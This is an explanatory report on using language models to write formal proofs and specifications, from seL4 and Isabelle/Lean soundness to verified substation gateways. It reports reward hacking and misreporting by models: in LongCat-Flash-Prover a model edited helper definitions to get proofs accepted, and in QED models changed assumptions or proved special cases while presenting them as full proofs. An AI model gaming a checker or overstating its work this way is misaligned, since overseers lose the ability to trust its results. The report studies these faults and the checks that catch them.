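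Some specifications need little writing. For the 123 open-source libraries, Anthropic and Theorem turned existing tests into statements to prove. "This program never crashes with a memory error" means the same thing for every library. But no such general property specifies when a circuit breaker may close.

Lahiri (2026), a researcher at Microsoft, argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is right, because the intention exists only in the user's head. Lahiri gives the example of a request to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, which could mean keeping one 2 or removing both. Both readings are valid, and reasoning about the sentence cannot settle which one the user wanted.

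The CLEVER audit found 13 more problems whose English had a valid reading that differed from the reference specification. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude to list every admissible reading of 105 problems on which its earlier specification had not matched the reference. Only 15 of its 290 candidates matched, though many of the references were faulty. These problems were short descriptions of simple functions, and a plant manual leaves more room for differing interpretations.

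Writing a specification requires knowing the plant as well as what its designers intend. *Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, a book on industrial accidents, describes a firefighting water supply with a low-pressure alarm. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but the pressure trapped in the pipe kept the alarm silent. An engineer could correctly prove that the alarm sounds exactly when the pressure falls below its limit. But the designers wanted to know whether water was available, and pressure was a poor measure of that. Somebody who knew the pipework might have noticed that it could hold pressure after the supply was shut off.

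The two positions are mostly compatible. Models can take over much of the translation into formal language, including fixing the typing errors and missing cases that took the seL4 team so much work. Someone responsible for the plant still has to decide what should happen in each case. How much money this saves depends on how the work divides between translating and deciding, and nobody seems to have measured that for a control device. Yang and colleagues write that specifications often take more effort than the proofs. The seL4 figures suggest that a first draft of the specification, at least, takes less.

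### Checks that find specification errors

Engineers can test a specification before any code exists. Lahiri describes two measures, both based on example inputs with their correct outputs. A specification is sound on those examples if it accepts all of them. To measure completeness, a program replaces the correct outputs with wrong ones and counts how many the specification rejects.

For the breaker, there are three examples, one for each mode, all starting with the breaker open. A third rule is useful for comparison:

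Rule C: if pos = open, then pos′ = closed exactly when mode = remote.

All three rules accept the correct outputs, so they are all sound. The wrong outputs separate them.

| Wrong output after a remote close command | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local mode: breaker closes | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Maintenance mode: breaker closes | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Remote mode: breaker stays open | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
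| Completeness | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

The table shows the missing mode in rule A and an easily overlooked gap in rule B. A controller that ignored every command to close would satisfy rule B.

Lahiri reports the same mistake in a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element in the result to appear in both lists, but did not require the result to include every common element, so an empty result always satisfied it. Expert reviewers had labelled this specification "strong", and an automated completeness test found the gap.

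These tests depend on somebody supplying the right outputs, and an engineer who has forgotten maintenance mode will not write an example for it. But a program can list every combination of mode and command and prompt the engineer for the right output in each case. TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, does something similar for ordinary code. It searches for inputs on which the model's candidate programs produce different results and has the user say which result is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used benchmark problems, but the method suits plant engineers, who can answer "Should the breaker close in maintenance mode?" without reading any logic.

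Verifiers can also try to prove consequences that they expect a specification to have. An attempt to prove from rule A that the breaker stays open throughout maintenance would fail, because a single remote command could close it. While trying to prove that seL4 preserves confidentiality, Klein and colleagues found that information could leak between programs in ways that surprised even people who had worked on the kernel for years. Some leaks involved deleting kernel objects or delivering interrupts. The correctness proof had not revealed the leaks because the code matched its specification. The team changed the scheduler, but dealt with the other leaks by requiring engineers to configure the system in ways that close them.

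Proving consequences of a specification costs more than testing and finds only the problems that somebody thought to check for. But the consequences are short statements, and a plant operator can judge "the breaker never closes during maintenance" more easily than the full set of rules behind it.

Independent review can catch mistakes that the author of a specification keeps repeating. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes a cheap form of this, in which software writes the specification in two very different formal languages and checks whether the two versions agree. Disagreement is a good reason to recheck the specification, but agreement is weaker evidence that it is correct, because a model may misinterpret a requirement the same way in both languages.

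*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) raises this concern about tests that models write for their own software, and cites research showing that models used as judges favour their own output. A different model helps only if it doesn't miss the same errors. For the breaker, the most useful reviewer is someone who knows the maintenance procedures and works from the English requirement before seeing the code, because code that closes the breaker in maintenance mode makes rule A look complete.

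## What a checked machine-written proof does and does not establish

In Isabelle, whether a theorem holds does not depend on who or what wrote its proof, because a small part of the program carries out every step itself. Even with a sound specification, an engineer may hesitate to trust a proof from a language model, since models make things up. He and colleagues' system, for example, kept citing lemmas that did not exist. Such inventions can waste time but should never become theorems.

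### Only a small core can create theorems

In Isabelle, formulas and theorems are different kinds of data. Anyone can write down the formula F ∩ dom(own) = ∅, whether or not it is true. A theorem is a record with three parts, (Γ, Θ, φ), which certifies that the formula φ follows from the assumptions Γ, given the definitions and axioms in Θ. According to Blasum, Havle and Tverdyshev (2015), in *Used Formal Methods*, a guide to using Isabelle in security certification, only a few operations can create such a record. All of them are in Isabelle's core. (Isabelle's developers call it a kernel, but it has nothing to do with operating systems.)

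One such operation takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". Suppose a model tries to prove that page 5 of the toy kernel is not free. It uses the theorem "if page 5 has an owner, page 5 is not free" and asserts that page 5 has an owner. The operation accepts only theorems, so the proof fails unless that assertion is already a theorem.

Everything that searches for proofs is outside the core, including Isabelle's simplifier, Sledgehammer and any language model. These tools only suggest steps, which the core then has to carry out. When Sascha Böhme made Isabelle redo proofs found by Z3, a heavily tested automatic solver, this exposed errors in Z3.

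The core is also software and can have bugs. *Isabelle's Metalogic* acknowledges that most proof assistants have had soundness problems, meaning bugs that let a user prove something false. One in Isabelle came from running the core on several threads at once. Lean had two in one week of July 2026. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found the earlier one with help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The other bug came to light when Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance, produced a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. The "disproof" had no visible gap. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a short proof of "false", and Lean's developers published a fix an hour after receiving the report, according to the postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The bug also got past comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking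 untrusted proofs. According to Lean's release notes, an independent checker, nanoda, did not have this bug. But nanoda had recently had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single false proof could exploit both.

Bugs like these have rarely mattered in practice. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list exchange with Schmalz (2012) that he had never seen a soundness bug spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties. But he wrote this before language models. A model that tries thousands of scripts until one passes is much more likely to hit a bug in the core than a person, who would do so only by accident.

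A second checker is therefore more useful than it used to be. Isabelle can record every step of a proof so that a separate program can check it. *Isabelle's Metalogic* (2021) describes such a program, which was itself proved correct in Isabelle. The program is slow, and the records are very large. Blasum and colleagues thought a second check was necessary only when someone had a concrete suspicion of fraud.

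### How an accepted proof can mislead

Blasum and colleagues consider a faulty Isabelle core a very small risk. They worry more about how people use Isabelle, because a large project has many places to hide a bogus proof. The table lists six problems, each of which could undermine the toy kernel's main theorem, that every operation keeps free pages and owned pages apart.

| Problem | Example in the toy kernel | Check | Who can do it |
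|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholder command | "sorry" replaces the proof about free | Build the whole project with placeholders forbidden | Software |
| Added axiom | A new axiom rules out returning a page twice | List the axioms behind the theorem | Software lists them; a reader judges any new ones |
| Trusted external tool | A solver answers "true", and Isabelle creates the theorem without a proof | List the outside results behind the theorem | Software, if the project bans such results |
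| Changed definition | dom(own) now means the empty set | Compare definitions with an approved copy | Software, once a reader has approved the original |
| Precondition that never holds | The theorem about free covers only pages that are both free and owned | Prove that some state meets the precondition | Software checks the proof; a reader judges whether the state is realistic |
| Different theorem | The theorem about alloc covers only the case where F is empty | Compare the statement with an approved copy | Software, once a reader has approved the original |

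Proof engineers routinely use placeholders such as Isabelle's "sorry" command, which closes any goal, to test the outline of a proof before filling in the details. The final build of a project is supposed to reject "sorry", but the version of Isabelle released in December 2025 did not. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, traces the fault to confused settings that made Isabelle treat the commands in a build as interactive. A replacement came out in January. Zhang and colleagues used the faulty version to test their model on three security projects outside seL4, but they rejected any script containing a placeholder, so the fault should not have affected their results.

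Searching scripts for the word "sorry" does not catch every incomplete proof. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a Lean proof of a competition problem by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. The script did not contain the word, so it passed a text scan, but Lean's list of the axioms behind the theorem included sorryAx, which marks an unproved goal. The script had triggered a bug in Lean's "apply?" command, which Lean's developers have since fixed. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) identifies at least three of DeepSeek's claimed proofs that passed because of this bug.

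Isabelle also tags theorems that depend on "sorry" or on an unchecked outside result, but Blasum and colleagues warn that the tag can get lost. Every type in Isabelle's logic must have at least one member, and anyone who defines a new type has to prove this. Suppose a model defines a type of pages numbered below zero and uses "sorry" for this proof. No such page exists, so the claim that one does can be used to prove anything, and later theorems that use the type carry no tag. Checking only the final theorem would miss this, so the build has to reject placeholders throughout the project.

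Outside tools are safe when they only suggest proof steps, as Sledgehammer does, but risky when a proof assistant accepts their answers without checking them. Lean can settle some claims by compiling and running a program and accepting the result. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploits a bug in a function that cuts up text strings to get a nonsensical proof of the theorem accepted. The bug was not in Lean's core proof checker, and listing the axioms the proof uses shows that it relies on compiled code.

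A kernel project cannot always ban such tools. The proof that seL4's binary matches its C code relies partly on two solvers, Z3 and SONOLAR. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* says that these solvers do not give the same level of assurance as Isabelle, though it rates the combination of tools very highly.

Changed definitions are harder to guard against because a theorem can keep the same wording while its meaning changes. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model learned to exploit a loophole of this kind while training on mathematics problems in Lean. The researchers rewarded the model when Lean accepted its file and the target theorem was unchanged, but the model could edit the rest of the file, including helper definitions and commands. Its success rate rose sharply around the 80th training step. The researchers investigated, added a stricter inspection of the whole file, and resumed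 training from that step.

| Test on 1,024 training problems | Cheating model | Model after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Lean accepts the file | 1,003 | 715 |
| The target theorem is also unchanged | 999 | 702 |
| The file also passes the stricter inspection | 286 | 499 |

A company choosing between these two models by the looser tests would have picked the one with far fewer valid proofs. The cheating arose without anyone intending to deceive, because the training rewarded accepted proofs and cheating was the easiest way to get them.

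A definition can also be wrong from the start, and then comparing it with an approved copy doesn't help. The newsletter Computer Things gives binary search as an example. This method finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle, and people had proved it correct for integers of unlimited size. A typical program finds the middle by adding two positions and halving the sum. On a real machine, that sum can exceed the largest number an integer variable can hold, and the program fails. The proof was valid, but a reader had to notice that it assumed integers without the machine's size limit.

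A similar gap exists whenever a proof is about a translation of the code. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which tests whether models can fix software with machine-checked proofs, relies on test runs and audits to show that the running patch matches the one in the proof. For seL4, an untrusted program translates the C code into Isabelle, and Blasum and colleagues advise scepticism about this step. On 32-bit Arm, the binary proof largely closes the gap, because it shows that the machine code behaves as the C code is assumed to behave in the correctness proof.

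Preconditions need a different kind of check. *Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the French research institute Inria, requires developers to show that their assumptions can all hold at once. Its example is a system in which merging two capabilities produces one that permits exactly what either of them permitted. Capabilities and actions are represented by numbers. A capability permits an action if its number is at least as large as the action's, and merging two capabilities keeps the larger number. All the assumptions hold under these definitions, so they don't contradict one another.

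An artificial example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions proves only that those assumptions are consistent. For a substation controller, it would be more useful to check that the device's actual state after start-up meets the preconditions of the kernel's theorems.

Substituting a different theorem is the easiest problem to catch. *QED* (2026) describes models that, when asked to prove a mathematical statement, changed an assumption or proved only a special case, then presented the result as a proof of the original. In a proof assistant, people can write the statement in a file that the model cannot edit, and a program can confirm that the model has proved that statement.

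If a kernel's definitions and specification were locked in the same way, agents could still add their own invariants and helper definitions, as they did for xv6. A mistake in one of these additions might make the proof fail, but it could not weaken the final theorem as long as its statement doesn't use any of them.

The team would also need to restrict ML, the language Isabelle is written in, because ML code in a proof file can disguise a placeholder or an axiom. Blasum and colleagues advise evaluators to ban ML or inspect it with particular care. A total ban would not work for seL4, whose tools for reasoning about C contain a lot of ML, but a team could freeze those tools and reject any new ML from a model.

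### What seL4's proofs assume

A valid proof applies to a real device only if the proof's assumptions hold there. seL4's developers list the following:

- **Hardware:** the processor works as the model predicts, within its operating conditions, and nobody has tampered with it.
- **Assembly code:** about 340 lines on Arm, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel, are correct.
- **Boot code:** about 1,200 lines load the kernel and leave it in a correct starting state.
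- **Caches and address translation:** the kernel manages the processor's fast copies of memory and of page-table entries correctly.
- **The kernel's own use of memory:** the developers have identified every condition needed for memory to behave normally while the kernel runs. They proved those conditions, but Isabelle cannot tell whether they missed one.
- **Direct memory access (DMA):** no device writes to memory on its own in a way that damages the kernel.

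The DMA assumption matters a great deal for the substation controller because a network card with DMA writes incoming data straight into memory, bypassing the protection that the processor enforces on programs. An intruder who takes over the card's driver may be able to make the card overwrite the kernel or the breaker logic. The developers therefore require drivers for such devices to be formally verified if the proof is to apply. A driver for a device without DMA cannot break the kernel's security, although on some processors it could halt the system by writing to the wrong device register.

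The confidentiality theorem applies only if engineers also configure the kernel as *seL4 from general purpose to proof information flow enforcement* prescribes. According to slides from NICTA (2013), that version of the proof also requires that DMA be disabled and that the kernel deliver no interrupts from devices. Without interrupts, a driver has to keep checking whether its device has new data. That may be acceptable for a sensor read at regular intervals, but it is awkward for a busy network connection.

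The confidentiality proof does not cover timing. In *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4*, Sison (2026) gives the example of two programs that share a cache. When one program reads memory, it changes what is in the cache. The other can then time its own reads and infer from a slow one which part of memory the first program used. If which part it used depends on a secret key, the second program learns something about the key without reading any forbidden memory.

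Time Protection is a set of seL4 mechanisms designed to close such channels, but its verification was still under way in June 2026. The existing refinement proof is not enough, because two versions of the kernel can produce the same results while touching different memory addresses. For example, the C code might read an extra address and ignore the value, which would leave the result correct but still change the cache. *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection* (Liang, 2025) works towards proving that the C code stays within the same part of memory as the Haskell version.

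Cheaper proofs do not by themselves remove any of these assumptions. Even if a model had written the whole seL4 proof in an afternoon, a badly controlled network card could still overwrite the kernel. The assumptions matter because seL4's developers have found small defects in every class of unverified code, even in verified configurations.

Cheaper proofs could, however, make it affordable to prove more. seL4's developers believe they could in principle replace all their specific assumptions about the kernel's low-level code with theorems. They had already verified an earlier version of the boot code against an executable specification, and other groups have verified assembly code and hardware management. The hard part is combining such proofs in a single framework. The xv6 proof, which covers boot code and works at the level of machine instructions, suggests that agents can help.

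Some assumptions would remain even then, because no proof can establish that a particular chip matches its model or that a technician installed the right configuration.

### Whether anyone needs to read the proof

AutoReal-Prover proved 341 seL4 theorems, and 93.55% of its proofs differ from the human ones. Zhang and colleagues present this as evidence that the model was not simply reproducing proofs it had seen. By their count, the model's proofs are no more complicated, averaging 6.0 methods, lemmas and definitions each, compared with 6.1 in the human versions. But engineers who know the seL4 proofs well would have to learn new arguments before they could repair the model's proofs by hand.

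Zhang and colleagues also checked AutoReal-Prover's English explanations of all 670 steps in the successful proofs and found that 94 (14%) were inaccurate. Of these, 84 explained "done", the command that ends a proof, and often mentioned unrelated lemmas. These errors are fairly harmless because "done" only confirms that no goals remain. The researchers give an error rate of 1.49% for the other steps, but they seem to have divided the 10 remaining errors by all 670 steps, including those for "done", so the true rate is probably a little higher, though still low.

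The explanations help maintainers but should not count as evidence. Isabelle checks the commands but not the English, so a model can make things up in an explanation as it can in any other text. The low error rate applies only to proofs that worked.

Assessors don't have to follow a checked proof script to know that the theorem holds, so they would do better to spend their time on the theorem, the definitions it uses and its assumptions. For seL4, that is a much smaller job because the specification is only about 3% as long as the hand-written proof, although a careful assessor would also read the models of C and the hardware.

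Under existing rules, ANSSI and Inria also require developers to keep proof scripts "readable and reviewable", and suggest splitting up scripts of more than about 100 lines. They accept that Coq's core, not the script, guarantees the result. But evaluators may want to edit a project to look for contradictory assumptions, which is easier if they understand its structure. A team that submitted a proof like the 1.6-million-line one for xv6 would have to show that it was well organised, or persuade the assessor to accept other checks instead.

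Assessors also have to judge whether a proof supports the claims made about a product. Makers of critical systems often have to submit structured arguments called assurance cases. Nemouchi, Foster and colleagues point out in *Isabelle/SACM* that these arguments can rarely be entirely formal, because people have to validate the models behind the proofs by informal means. An assessor who skips the proof scripts would still need to ask, for example, how the manufacturer knows that its network card cannot write to the breaker's memory.

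Maintenance gives manufacturers a stronger reason to care about readability. A hard-to-read script does little harm if agents can do every repair, but the xv6 agents struggled most when specifications and invariants had to change, and an engineer who steps in at that point needs to understand why the old proof worked. A sensible compromise would be to require clear invariants and well-organised main lemmas, and let models write the routine scripts beneath them in any style.

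## From a verified kernel to a verified control device

Utilities buy kernels as part of devices such as substation gateways, which pass measurements and commands between a control room and the equipment in one substation. A gateway contains at least seven kinds of software, and the kernel proof has different implications for each.

| Part | What the kernel proof guarantees | What it leaves open |
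|---|---|---|
| Kernel | It behaves as its specification says | Hardware faults and leaks through timing |
| Start-up configuration | The kernel enforces the access rights it receives | Whether the engineer intended those rights |
| Device drivers | A faulty driver can use only the memory and devices it has rights to | Whether the driver works, and where a network card with direct memory access writes |
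| Network stack, which assembles messages from network traffic | An intruder who takes it over stays in its compartment | Lost, altered or invented messages |
| Control protocol, which turns messages into commands | An intruder who takes it over stays in its compartment | Whether "open breaker 4" comes out as "open breaker 4" |
| Application, which decides whether to carry out a command | Other parts cannot change its code or data | Whether its rules are right |
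| Update mechanism | Other parts cannot overwrite the stored software | Whether it installs a forged update |

Apart from the kernel's own correctness, these guarantees hold only if the start-up configuration hands out the right access rights.

The update mechanism is the hardest part to contain, because it is designed to replace the others. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (Heiser, Velickovic and colleagues, 2025) describes an indirect attack in which an intruder could take over an unimportant component, use it to obtain the key the device uses to check updates, and then install altered versions of the critical software. A gateway therefore needs confidentiality as well as integrity, even if none of its measurements are secret.

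### Containing the parts nobody has proved

An engineer can leave a part unproved if the worst it could do with its access rights is tolerable. Suppose every command from the control room carries a serial number and a code computed from a secret key. A small component, the checker, sits behind the network stack and passes on only commands with a valid code and a new number. An intruder in the network stack then can't forge a command or replay an old one. The engineer has to trust the checker, but not the much larger network stack.

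The intruder can still drop every message. Isolation stops a failed part from damaging the others, but nothing takes over the failed part's work, so the control room would lose contact with the substation. Losing contact during a storm could be as harmful as a forged command.

The best-known example of containing old software this way is Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In a DARPA programme, engineers moved its mission computer's existing software into virtual machines on seL4, then moved critical functions into separate components. During a test flight in February 2017, the mission computer came under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect the aircraft's safe operation.

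This is a good test of containment because the attackers got into part of the system. But it was one flight, the organisers chose the attacks, and the kernel proof did not cover the critical components themselves. The most useful lesson for a gateway maker may be the order of work. It could first put its old protocol software into a virtual machine, then write and prove a separate checker, without rewriting everything at once.

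### From a system description to access rights

On bare seL4, an engineer has to assign every piece of memory and every capability by hand. Heiser and his co-workers call seL4 the "assembly language of operating systems" and blame this for its limited use more than a decade after its proof. The seL4 Microkit is a small framework that hides most of these details. Its users build a system out of four things:

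- protection domains, which are compartments that each hold one program;
- channels, through which two domains notify each other;
- procedure calls from one domain to another;
- memory regions, which one or more domains can use.

The Microkit suits devices with a fixed set of components, such as most control equipment. The engineer lists the domains, channels and memory regions in a description file, and a tool computes the capabilities each component needs. *Verifying the seL4 Microkit* (Weibel, Kocsis and colleagues, 2024) verifies the translation of this file into CapDL, a language for describing access rights in seL4. On 32-bit Arm, seL4's verified start-up program can then create those rights on the device.

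These proofs guarantee that the device gets the access rights in the description, but the description itself may be wrong. In the gateway, write a → b if component a can send messages to b or write to memory that b reads. The engineer intends:

network → checker → application → breaker.

For safety, every path from the network stack to the breaker must pass through the checker. A program can test this by deleting the checker from the graph and looking for a remaining path. In this design, there is none. Suppose a programmer later adds an event log. The network stack writes to it, and the log component shares a memory region with the application. This adds the path network → log → application, so an intruder may be able to influence the application without a valid code. The verified tools would set up this flawed design exactly as described, but the path test would find the new path.

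The test takes few resources to run and needs no language model. It also gives a person something short to review, though it can't show whether the application treats the log's data as harmless text or as commands.

### Push-button proofs of small components

Every program on the Microkit uses a library of about 300 lines of C to communicate with seL4. An error in this library would invalidate proofs about any application that relies on it. Weibel and colleagues verified the library with automatic solvers instead of writing Isabelle scripts. They call this push-button verification because, once somebody has set up the tools and written the specification, the proof runs by itself, and developers can rerun it after changing the code.

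To prove a Hoare triple {P} C {Q}, such a tool uses a solver to search for a state in which P is true but wp(C, Q), the weakest condition that guarantees Q after C, is false. If no such counterexample exists, the triple holds.

Suppose a network driver keeps messages in eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and t is the slot it will use next. After each message, the code adds 1 to t. P and Q are both t < 8. The condition wp(C, Q) is t + 1 < 8, and the solver returns the counterexample t = 7, because the code doesn't go back to slot 0 after slot 7. With t := (t + 1) mod 8, the condition becomes (t + 1) mod 8 < 8, which is always true, so the proof is complete.

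Solvers become less effective as code gets more complicated, and Heiser and colleagues expect them to work best on small, simple modules. For such code, solvers had already removed much of the cost of writing proofs before language models became good at it. Models could help more with the specifications, or with components that are slightly too hard for a solver.

Ordinary programs also raise the problem of interruption, which the seL4 proof mostly avoids. The kernel handles each call without letting another interrupt it, but it can interrupt a program running on top of it at any moment. The Microkit never runs two of a component's handler functions at once, so a verifier can treat each handler as uninterrupted code, except where it uses memory that other components can change.

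That exception matters for the gateway. Suppose the checker reads the command "open breaker 4" from memory that the network stack can also write to, and finds that its code is valid. An intruder in the network stack then changes "open" to "close" before the application reads the same memory. A proof that treats the checker as running alone would not rule this out. The checker has to copy the command into private memory, check the copy, and pass on only the copy.

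Weibel and colleagues list several limits of their 2024 proof: it does not support seL4's mixed-criticality features, it covers only 32-bit processors, and its end-to-end argument has gaps, including the step that translates the specification from Haskell into the solvers' language. They proved that each component's copy of the library behaves correctly. Guarantees about the whole system, with several components and the kernel working together, remained a long-term objective.

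### Building an operating system from provable parts

LionsOS, from the same university group, extends this approach to drivers, networking and file systems. It splits each service into modules that each do one job, and uses seL4 to isolate them. An Ethernet driver, for example, only translates between one particular network card and a standard interface. Two other modules, called virtualisers, share the card between programs, one for outgoing traffic and one for incoming.

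The driver passes the addresses of messages and has no access to their contents, so an intruder who takes it over cannot simply read the traffic. But the driver controls where the card writes incoming data, so drivers for cards with direct memory access still need to be verified.

Incoming messages show how the design separates decisions. Heiser and colleagues give three ways to deliver them:

- The virtualiser gives a program access to each message as it arrives and later takes the access away. This requires more privilege in the virtualiser.
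- All programs can read one shared region. This is simple, but each program can read the others' messages.
- A separate copier puts each program's messages into its own region, at the cost of extra copying.

A gateway with a maintenance web page should avoid the shared region, because an attacker who broke into the web server could read every command from the control room. This choice doesn't affect the driver or the programs that receive the messages, so proofs about them should still hold if the method changes.

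LionsOS also avoids general-purpose policies. The designer of each device picks a simple rule for what happens when several programs overload the network, such as taking turns or giving one program priority. Linux is meant to suit every use, and Heiser and colleagues report that its scheduler has grown from about 11,000 lines of code in 2011 to more than 30,000. A gateway does the same job for years, so it has little need for Linux's flexibility.

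Small modules should also reduce proof effort, which grows roughly with the square of specification size. LionsOS modules, unlike the parts of seL4 itself, have narrow interfaces that the kernel enforces, so verifiers can prove them independently.

Splitting a system into many parts makes the processor switch between them more often. Each switch takes 400 to 600 cycles, or about half a microsecond on a processor running at one billion cycles per second. Heiser and colleagues found that LionsOS nevertheless outperforms Linux. LionsOS is a promising place to try cheaper proofs, but its verification was still a design goal in 2025, so a gateway maker could not yet buy it with the proofs included.

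### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Many parts of a gateway could come from open-source libraries, so the most relevant evidence about language models is the October 2026 project by Anthropic and Theorem. The project started from fuzz tests, small programs that feed huge numbers of generated inputs to a library and check for crashes. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026), the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software.

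EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes 239 test programs and theorems about whether each one exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs cover all inputs below 64 MB. A fuzz test can try only a tiny share of these inputs, because the number of them has more than 150 million digits.

The work also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Claude prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML, which substations use for configuration files. A buffer overflow writes data past the end of a block of memory, and intruders commonly use such errors to take over programs.

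These proofs complement isolation in the gateway. A proof that the message parser cannot crash makes a takeover less likely, and the kernel limits the damage if another part fails.

The proofs run to about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. No manufacturer would pay people to write them. Claude could write them in bulk partly because every test program had the same kind of theorem, so it could reuse one set of tools.

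The theorems concern programs compiled for RISC-V with musl, a compact version of the standard C library, in a modelled Linux environment. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors with a different C library, glibc. Leip (2026) illustrates the added difficulty in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*. The musl function for comparing two pieces of text has 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the version glibc selected for Leip's x86 processor has 316, including 45 jumps. A simple C program with glibc also executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before its own code begins.

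The security companies Zellic and V12 began their x86 project in mid-September 2026, using frontier models with expert guidance. By the end of October they had published a proof covering full runs of one program with glibc. The proof applies to a specific processor and assumes, among other things, that Linux never refuses a request for memory. The theorem also holds if the program crashes during start-up, before its own code begins. So proofs are starting to cover common processors, but a gateway maker can't assume that a proof for RISC-V applies to its own hardware.

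### Why a no-crash proof is easier than a kernel proof

For a test program, the theorem has roughly this form:

For every input x smaller than 64 MB, run(x) ends normally.

A kernel's functional-correctness theorem has to cover every state that earlier calls could have left behind:

Whenever the kernel receives a call in a state that satisfies the invariants, its response matches the specification and the new state also satisfies the invariants.

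A program can satisfy the no-crash theorem and still be useless. For example, the gateway's parser could turn "open breaker 4" into "close breaker 4" and still exit normally every time. Proving functional correctness would require a specification that defines the right command for each message.

A test program also starts fresh each time. Suppose a parser fails to release 100 bytes of memory after every message. A test that handles one small message and exits will pass, but a gateway that handles one message per second with 64 MB of free memory will run out in about a week. To rule that out, somebody has to find an invariant about memory use and prove that it holds after every message.

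The test programs are also single-threaded, so they do one thing at a time. Suppose two processor cores run the toy kernel's alloc at once. Both read page 3 as the first on the list before either removes it, and each gives it to an application. Either call would be correct if it ran alone. Two calls of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof has to cover all of them, for example by showing that only one core can use the list at a time.

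Current models can still help verify a concurrent kernel, since the xv6 proof covers several cores and a long-running system. But two experts designed that proof and supervised the agents closely. It is better evidence of how difficult a system models can help with than the library proofs, which better indicate what models can do in bulk. Neither shows that models can produce functional-correctness proofs for device software in bulk.

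The project did take a step in that direction. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data-compression format, matches the format's published standard. Control protocols have published standards too. Device makers that use the same protocol could share the cost of turning its standard into a formal specification, though each would still have to specify its own application rules.

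### How models cope with large projects

Device software would come with its own definitions and lemmas, which a model would not have seen in textbooks or mathematics libraries. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle such material, using 500 theorems from 23 software-verification projects in Lean. Models had eight attempts at each theorem and three rounds of repair for failed attempts. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, proved 41.0% of the theorems when given only the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8% when also given as much of the rest of the project as would fit.

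With the wider context, Gemini proved 43.7% of the theorems from 21 ordinary-sized projects but only 10.9% of those from the two largest. The success rate also fell when definitions rested on long chains of other definitions, from 32.6% for chains of up to three links to 15.6% for chains of seven or more. The trend is clear, but these two rates and the one for chains in between are all below the overall average, so they may leave out some of the tasks.

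A smaller comparison helps explain the low scores. On 100 of the theorems, Gemini proved 65% when given the statements of earlier lemmas in the same file and 41% without them. A team starting a new driver would have no such lemmas.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) introduces a harder test called Dalek-Bench, based on a verified version of a cryptography library used in products such as the messaging app Signal. A gateway would need similar code to check that commands and updates are genuine. Tan ran GPT-5.3 Codex on 30 of Dalek-Bench's 190 tasks.

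| Method | Tasks solved, out of 30 | Reported cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct proof with repairs | 3 | $8.75 | $2.92 |
| Direct proof with repairs and Lean tools | 5 | $207.53 | $41.51 |
| Splitting the proof into smaller goals, with tools and a reviewer | 2 | $127.51 | $63.76 |

Tan calls these results preliminary. The last run was unfinished, and some of the costs may be incomplete. A version of the splitting method had raised the number of small programming problems solved from 12 to 18 out of 26, but a method that works on small programs may not help in a large project.

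Dalek-Bench's scoring understates how much the models can prove. A solution counts only if it proves the main theorem and every helper theorem. A typical task has ten helper theorems, and the largest has 179. A model with an independent 90% chance of proving each theorem would complete a typical task only 31% of the time (0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31). In a real project, an engineer could keep the finished proofs and work on the rest.

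The models in both tests are also several generations old. The xv6 and library projects are stronger evidence of what current models can do, and they show that these scores are not an upper limit. The tests still help predict where the remaining cost will be, because long chains of definitions and missing lemmas are normal in new system software.

Engineers at the company Runtime Verification saw a similar pattern when they translated cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean and gave some of the theorems to AI provers (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026, *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*). One prover, Aleph, proved that a calculated value never exceeds either of two limits. The provers reliably handled simple case splits and arithmetic, but the engineers still had to find loop invariants (conditions that hold on every pass through a loop) and design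 the specifications. Aleph's two theorems are a very small sample. Later agents have proposed useful invariants, as in the garbage-collector project, so this division of labour has probably shifted already.

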